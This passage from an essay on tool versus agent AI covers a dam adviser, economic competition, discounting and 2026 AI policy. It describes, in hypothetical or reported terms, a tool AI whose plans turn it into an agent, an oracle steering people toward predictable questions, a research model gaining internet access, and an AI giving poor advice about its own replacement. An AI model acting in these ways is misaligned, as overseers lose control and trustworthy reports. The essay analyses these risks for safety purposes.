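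Scientist AI is a promising way to build a tool without hidden goals, but it wouldn't have especially few parts. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to retain the information that an ordinary language model needs, so its weights would probably be just as complex. The guardrail also relies on the predictor that produced the answer, so one error in the predictor can make both the answer and the check wrong.

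### When the best plan is an agent

Suppose a tool works as intended, and its owners ask it for the best way to reach some goal with the resources they have. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong objects that the tool is itself one of those resources. It may be much smarter than the people who would otherwise carry out the plan, so for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

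One reader replied that a tool is passive, so if people tell it to complete one finite task and stop, creating an agent would break the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan to create an agent. The instruction limits the tool's actions but not the plan's contents.

Drexler's report gives a better reply, which is that developers can optimise an adviser for the results people would get if they followed its advice, without rewarding it for persuading them to follow it. The adviser then gains nothing by hiding what a plan involves, and it can offer several options with their drawbacks and risks. Drexler warned that competition might still favour advisers with perversely appealing messages. The reply also covers only the version of Armstrong's plan in which the adviser hides what the plan involves. An honest adviser might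 still rank "let me run this" first, and the owners would have to keep refusing an option that really did look better.

Another reader asked how anyone could stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. Over centuries, this seems the most likely way for Armstrong's worry to come true, and it doesn't require a clever plan. Operators might let the tool send routine orders at night, then at weekends, and after a few decades nobody would remember how to do the job without it.

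### What a tool removes and what it adds

Limiting an AI system to giving advice leaves much of it the same. The training code can be just as short. The weights are about as complex, and as hard to inspect, because a good adviser has to know roughly as much as a good agent.

The biggest gain from limiting an AI to being a tool is a simpler scaffold. The scaffold doesn't need a loop that runs for days, and it can't spend money, send orders or retrain the model. A person looks at the result between steps, so an early error is less likely to spoil a long job. The hardware still depends on the same factories, although owners can switch a tool off between questions and may need fewer machines.

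The operators are a new part in series with the tool, because good advice is useless if nobody carries it out properly. They also retire, so an institution has to recruit and train their successors for as long as the tool runs, and somebody has to fund that institution.

### A dam adviser for 300 years

The owners of a large hydroelectric dam might want good advice for 300 years on how much water to release each day. If they keep the reservoir too full, it has no room for a flood, and if they keep it too low, the towns downstream run short of water in a drought. Over the centuries, sediment fills part of the reservoir, the climate shifts and the towns grow.

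The owners could install a frozen predictor that gives human operators a forecast of each possible release's effects, based on the latest measurements. Or they could install an agent that controls the gates itself and updates its own weights as conditions change.

| | Frozen predictor with operators | Self-updating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that must work | Fixed weights, a short program, a computer, sensors, gates, trained operators | Changing weights, a scaffold, a training system, checks on updates, computers, sensors, automatic gates |
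| Dependencies | Spare computers and sensors; an authority that trains about 20 generations of operators | Spare computers and sensors; more chips for training; fresh data; secure networks; outside auditors |
| Likely failures | Advice that no longer suits the reservoir; operators who stop checking; an authority that closes | A bad update; instant action on a false reading; an intruder who takes over the gates; goals that drift |
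| Who repairs it | Engineers replace computers and restore the weights from an archive, but can't correct a flaw in the weights | The agent fixes much of its software and orders parts, but outsiders have to find flaws in its judgment |

The dam generates its own electricity, which removes one dependency from both designs. The agent has an advantage in a flash flood at three in the morning because it can open the gates within seconds. It can also adapt to the sediment, while the predictor has to make predictions for a reservoir unlike any in its training data.

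Operators protect the dam only while they pay attention. Suppose the predictor gives dangerously bad advice once in ten years on average, and the operators catch it 99% of the time. Bad advice then gets through once in 1,000 years on average, and the chance of this happening at least once in 300 years is 26%. If decades of good advice make the operators careless and they catch only 90%, the chance rises to 95%. The authority could test them with deliberately wrong advice, much as airport software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert.

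The agent depends on its updates in a similar way. At the rates used earlier for a model that goes stale and sometimes receives a flawed update, updating every two years gives the same 26% chance of a serious failure in 300 years, while updating every month gives 97%. All these rates are invented, so the matching 26% figures don't mean the two designs are equally safe. But owners of the predictor would benefit most from spending on the operators' vigilance, and owners of the agent from spending on checking its updates.

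The authority also has to survive. For a 90% chance of lasting 300 years, its chance of closing in any year must be below about one in 2,800. Some institutions last that long. Rijnland, a Dutch water board, has managed water since the 13th century, although mergers have reduced the number of Dutch water boards from thousands to 21. The agent would also depend on a lasting institution, because somebody would still have to repair the concrete.

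Scientist AI's guardrail would need changes before it suited the dam. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that an agent needs a conservative default action instead. In a flood, giving no answer could be the worst choice. Limiting the total risk over 300 years would also be hard. If the owners let the adviser raise the log-odds of disaster by 0.1 in total (raising the odds by about 10%) and divided this equally among 110,000 daily answers, each answer could add less than one millionth to the log-odds. No predictor is likely to estimate risks that precisely.

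The owners could set a limit for each year instead. If the dam had a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each year without the adviser, a 10% rise in the odds would increase the risk over 300 years from 3.0% to only 3.2%. But yearly limits would miss slow harms, such as operators forgetting how to run the dam themselves.

The rule against rewarding consequences would also be hard to keep for so long. Suppose the authority replaces its predictor every few decades, dropping versions whose advice preceded a bad flood and keeping those whose advice preceded good years. It would be selecting predictors by their consequences, which the design forbids. The people responsible might never notice, because keeping what seems to work is ordinary good management.

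A dam does have some simple defaults. An ungated spillway, a fixed opening that lets water out when the reservoir gets too high, needs no power, signal or operator. The owners could also run the frozen predictor in advance and print its recommendations. A table covering 20 water levels, 20 rates of inflow and 52 weeks would have 20,800 entries and fill a book of about 200 pages. The book would do the job of the Clock's cam, and operators could use it even if every computer at the dam had failed. They would need new editions as sediment changed the reservoir.

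This works because the table has only three inputs. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, it would need more than a billion entries, and the questions people would ask a superintelligence would have far more than 30 inputs.

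## Does competition push developers towards complexity?

The owners of that dam can wait while an operator reads the advice, because no rival dam will take their customers if they are slow. AI companies have rivals, so a company whose simple, durable AI earns less than a rival's complicated one may go out of business long before anyone learns how durable its AI was.

### The cost of a person in the loop

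Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the best-known argument that tools will lose to agents. Half of the argument is economic and uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If one step takes a fraction f of a process's total time, speeding up all the other steps can't make the process more than 1/f times faster. When a person causes half the delay in a trading system, even a perfect algorithm can only double the system's speed.

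As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the time a job needs, so dropping it gives a larger speedup. Suppose a job used to take ten hours, nine for the analysis and one for a careful review. An AI that does the analysis in nine minutes cuts the total to 69 minutes, and dropping the review would make the job nearly eight times faster again. If a later AI needs only nine seconds, dropping the review makes the job about 400 times faster. Gwern expects owners to eventually accept an agent that is worse in several ways because it is so much quicker or cheaper.

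The reviewer may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Amdahl's law also shows where a tool can compete with an agent. If a drug trial takes a year and a committee spends one day reviewing the plan, removing the committee saves less than 0.3% of the time. The dam adviser is similar, except in a flash flood. A developer who wants to sell a tool should therefore look for work in which slow physical processes take up most of the time. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of a whole fleet failing at once could delay the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will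 always be there.

### Agents that choose what to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and computation learns more from the same effort. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to the nearest degree or so, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a compound breaks down. A model that learns from tests at random temperatures needs about 1,000 of them. If the model can pick each temperature itself, it can find the answer in ten tests by starting at 500, seeing whether the compound survives, and halving the range each time.

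Similar choices help at every level. A network can spend more computation on the hard parts of a question, a training program can pick the most useful examples, and another program can search for a better network design. Learning to predict human moves made AlphaGo about as good as a professional, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself. People also avoid the worst mistakes, so human records leave them out. A dam's records, for instance, contain very few catastrophic floods. A model that learns only from such records may do badly in unusual situations.

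A shorter version of the argument is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool and will beat it whenever acting helps. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must be able to learn when acting doesn't help.

This proves less than it seems to about a machine that has to last, because it compares only how well the two perform. An agent that never uses its internet connection still has one, which an intruder can use. An agent that could leave something alone also won't always do so, as OpenAI's two monitoring incidents suggest.

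Many of Gwern's examples are also compatible with a tool in the relevant sense, because they happen inside a single answer or before anyone uses the system. AlphaGo's self-play made its training more complicated, but its owners could freeze the trained system. Even the chemist could use a tool that suggests the next temperature, much as Karnofsky proposed, and run the ten tests by hand. The agent's advantage is that it doesn't have to wait for the chemist, whose speed limits the whole process under Amdahl's law. That advantage becomes decisive when learning takes millions of rounds in the real world. Scientist AI's designers deliberately give it up by fixing the system's data before training.

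Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. Developers have largely accepted both drawbacks. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 came mostly from reinforcement learning, as one would expect from Gwern's essay.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They grant that an AI could in theory be superhuman without being an agent, for example an oracle that only answers questions or a "myopic" system that optimises only for immediate results. But human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in later oversight, and they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous. They also doubt that an oracle is as passive as it looks. If it tries to minimise its future errors, it has an incentive to steer people towards questions with predictable answers.

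### How much agents might be worth

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tried to put a number on the economic pressure. It compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive, and output is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, A is the level of technology, and α is 0.35. In Agent World, AI systems also work in their own right:

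Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of workers each can replace, between one and ten. If agents doubled the effective workforce while capital and technology (A) stayed the same, output would rise by 57%. Agents can also do research, which raises A, and their number grows as the economy buys more computing power. The human population grows much more slowly in the model, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045.

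Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different guesses for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce, but only by about a tenth of a point a year.

The report gives inconsistent figures for how much larger the agent economy becomes by 2045: "nearly four times", three times, about 3.6 times and, in the table of results, 3.55. All of these are averages, and a few runs with explosive growth pull them up. An economy that grows 2.6 percentage points faster than one growing at 2% a year is only about 65% larger after 20 years, which is probably a better guide to a typical run.

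Sytsma's results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that somebody has worked out how to make agents safe, so no run includes a disaster. The second is that the number of people limits Tool World, which is why Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising. The tools are narrow systems that make a researcher at most 1.9 times as productive. A superintelligent adviser that could suggest the right experiment at the first attempt might raise productivity far more, so the model doesn't really compare a superintelligent tool with a superintelligent agent.

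The model does show how large the gains could look to a government or an investor. It also suggests that partial adoption may achieve little, since growth barely improved in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. Where they made up more than 90%, the lead by 2045 was very large, though the report again gives several figures for it, from 15 points a year to more than 30.

Even so, Sytsma calculates that tools would be the better choice if their safety and other benefits were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. That is a fairly low threshold if the danger is a global catastrophe. The threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the growth gap continues after 2045.

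### A collective action problem

Society as a whole might accept that bargain, but a single company usually can't. Suppose that two companies share a market worth 100. If both build the same kind of AI, they get 50 each. If only one builds a complex AI, it gets 80 and leaves 20 for its rival. Each complex AI also brings a risk of accidents that costs both companies 20 on average. All these numbers are invented, and they give one company the following profits:

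| | Rival builds a simple AI | Rival builds a complex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Build a simple AI | 50 | 0 |
| Build a complex AI | 60 | 10 |

A company earns 10 more by building the complex AI, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore build one, and each ends up with 10 when it could have had 50.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a team to build a superintelligence with limits. The team would build a series of systems for particular domains and restrict their autonomy, because people would have to contain and align an AI that keeps improving itself "in perpetuity". These systems would follow the example of a medical system that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. But Suleyman acknowledged a "collective action problem", because less safe versions of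 superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely.

Even the original plan wasn't entirely narrow. Alongside medicine and clean energy, it included an AI companion for everyone that would help them learn, act and be productive, activities that cover most of life.

The models that followed were even broader. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* presents a reasoning model as a step towards humanist superintelligence. The model's developers first trained three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for writing code and using tools as an agent, and one mainly for helpfulness and safety. They then merged the three into one model, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. Microsoft's product catalogue entry, *MAI Thinking 1*, lists a trillion weights and general-purpose training text, and names "agentic capability" as one of the model's two main aims. The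 website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises a "lightweight, agentic model" for programmers.

Microsoft's public statements have stayed cautious. In September 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that advanced AI must remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). The next day the company published a 37-page draft code to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman then published an essay criticising Anthropic for treating AI like an ethical human, which he thought could make the technology impossible to control (Euronews, 2026, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns*). But Nadella had also been pushing for companies to treat agents like employees, according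 to *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026). In November, *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported that Suleyman had called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, while Microsoft was racing to build frontier AI and adding agents to Windows 11.

Calling this a broken promise would be unfair, because an agent that edits code under supervision can still have limited autonomy, none of these models is a superintelligence, and the code of conduct hasn't taken effect yet. Still, Microsoft had three specialist models and chose to combine them. Customers find one model that does everything easier to use, and Microsoft's rivals already sell one.

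### What 200 years are worth today

Competition over features is part of the problem, but investors also give very little weight to the distant future. They compare amounts at different dates using a discount rate, which reflects what money could earn elsewhere. At 3% a year, a benefit t years away counts for 1/1.03^t of its full value, so a benefit 200 years away counts for about 1/370.

| Discount rate | $1 million in 20 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
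|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $820,000 | $370,000 | $137,000 |
| 3% | $554,000 | $52,000 | $2,700 |
| 8% | $215,000 | $455 | 21 cents |

Sytsma used an 8% discount rate for the main comparison between the two worlds. At that rate, a person would decline to spend a dollar today to prevent a $1 million loss in 200 years.

This leaves developers with little reason to build for the very long term. If an AI provides the same benefit every year, making it last forever instead of a century raises its present value by 5.5% at a discount rate of 3%, and by only 0.05% at 8%.

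A company can reasonably discount the future. If $2,700 earns 3% a year for 200 years, it will grow to about $1 million, and the people of that time may prefer the money to an old machine. But somebody has to look after the fund for 200 years, which is at least as hard as looking after the AI, and money can't make up for every kind of loss. The people who would benefit also can't bid for anything today. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it was ethically indefensible to count later enjoyments for less merely because they are later. Governments sometimes reduce this discounting without ending it. In 2003 Britain's Treasury introduced a discount rate that starts at 3.5% and falls over time, so a benefit 200 years away counts for about 1/160 as much as the same benefit today. At a constant 3.5%, it would count for about 1/970 as much.

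Rapid progress gives people less reason to want durable models, even if they value future benefits as much as present ones. If there is an even chance each year that something better will replace a model, the chance that anyone still uses it after ten years is about one in 1,000. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 less than two years after releasing it, so nobody would have paid much extra for a version that could run for 200 years.

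### Where reliability pays

Competition can also remove parts. NVIDIA removed the cables from its trays because they slowed assembly, and developers work hard to get the same ability from fewer chips. Companies readily simplify when a part costs them money now, but they are much less likely to do so when somebody else will bear the cost or it will come after they have gone.

Some contracts make the manufacturer pay for maintenance. Rolls-Royce charges many airlines a fixed amount for every hour an engine flies and maintains the engine itself, so it earns more from an engine that rarely needs work. Buyers who can't repair a machine may also accept lower performance. NASA's spacecraft have so far flown only with the less efficient generator that has no moving parts, though budgets were part of the reason.

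Liability can have a similar effect. In the example of the two companies, suppose a court makes whoever builds a complex AI pay for both companies' accidents. If its rival builds a simple AI, a company now earns 50 by building a simple one and 40 by building a complex one. If its rival builds a complex AI, it earns 20 and 10. The simple AI is the better choice either way, even without a rule on how to design AI. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. It also does nothing about harm in 200 years if the company has closed by then.

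A firm can suffer quickly for carelessness when its failures are visible. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that nobody had used for years, and a signal meant for the new software switched it on. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and a rival took it over within a year. Regulators also fined it for lacking adequate limits on its orders, a simple check that a small trusted core could perform. Gwern uses the same case to show the opposite pressure. A fast trading firm can't keep many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, they may not understand it in time.

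Licensing helps too, but it doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Regulators have to approve each airliner design, and airliners are extremely safe. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing wanted to respond quickly, so it put larger engines on the 737, which regulators had first approved in the 1960s. Changing an approved design was faster than getting a new one approved. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software to compensate, and that software could act on a reading from a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A rule that makes new designs hard to get approved can lead companies to keep patching old ones, and a licence for AI models might have the same effect.

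### Pauses, doubts and bills

AI companies have shown some restraint this year. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

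After the September pause, OpenAI simplified its system in one way by running frontier training without live internet access. It also added parts. Its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These precautions seem sensible, but each has to keep working. The pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of the time METR finds it takes for agents' time horizons to double. A leading company can evidently pause briefly without losing its place, but we can't tell from this whether it could do so for a year.

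Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Staff are also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

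Using a model only internally would remove the pressure to please customers. It would do little to reduce the pressure from rivals, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and an agent with broad access and few interruptions is better suited to that work.

Laws could address the collective action problem by binding every American developer at once. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit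 how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for five doublings at the current pace.

None of the bills is about keeping AI simple or making it last. The liability rule comes closest, because developers who had to pay for an agent's unintended actions would have a reason to allow fewer of them. Evaluations might help indirectly. If every change to a model required a new review, developers would probably change their models less often, just as the work of updating a proof discourages changes to seL4.

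National laws also don't bind foreign rivals. Genewein and colleagues point out that development could move to countries with weaker rules, and that states that adopted powerful technologies have tended to survive and expand at the expense of those that didn't. But they think a large, visible accident or a credible near miss could make further scaling politically impossible even where it remained profitable.

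### Simplifying after the race

Developers might reply that they should first build whatever works and simplify it later. Engineers did this with the seL4 kernel, which followed more than a decade of experience with earlier kernels of the same family, whose designers had learned how much they could leave out. A superintelligence could presumably help with its own redesign, and AI has already made formal proofs much less work to produce. If progress slowed, a model would stay useful for longer, so owners would have more reason to pay for one that lasted.

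Whether a company with little competition makes a long-lasting product depends partly on who pays for failures. From the mid-1920s the world's main light bulb makers belonged to a cartel that fined members whose bulbs lasted much longer than 1,000 hours, although many earlier bulbs had lasted longer. A shorter-lived bulb gives more light for the same electricity, but the limit also helped the makers sell more bulbs. America's twentieth-century telephone monopoly rented telephones to its customers and repaired them at its own expense, and its telephones were famously hard to break. A dominant AI company that charged for every upgrade would have the cartel's incentives, while one that had to guarantee its service for decades would have incentives closer to the telephone company's.

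Existing users could also make it hard to switch to a simpler system. seL4 has had a proof of correctness since 2009, but much of the world still runs on Linux, whose source code has roughly 40 million lines (mostly device drivers). Replacing the Linux kernel would mean changing or retesting much of the vast amount of software written for it. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on a complicated superintelligence, its owners couldn't easily switch it off while they built a simpler one. They would have to run both for years, and the simpler one would at first be worse at nearly everything.

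Developers might not know what they could safely remove, either. The makers of Fogbank didn't realise that an impurity mattered until they had lost it, and a superintelligence that had rewritten itself many times could contain thousands of such details. Asking the AI which parts matter would help only if people could check the answers, and an AI that expected the redesign to replace it might not give good ones.

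A merger or a law could end competition between companies, but competition between states might last as long as states do. Genewein and colleagues consider binding international rules an elusive and perhaps unrealistic goal. A government that believed its rivals were still improving their AI would be reluctant to freeze its own, even if all the country's companies had stopped competing.
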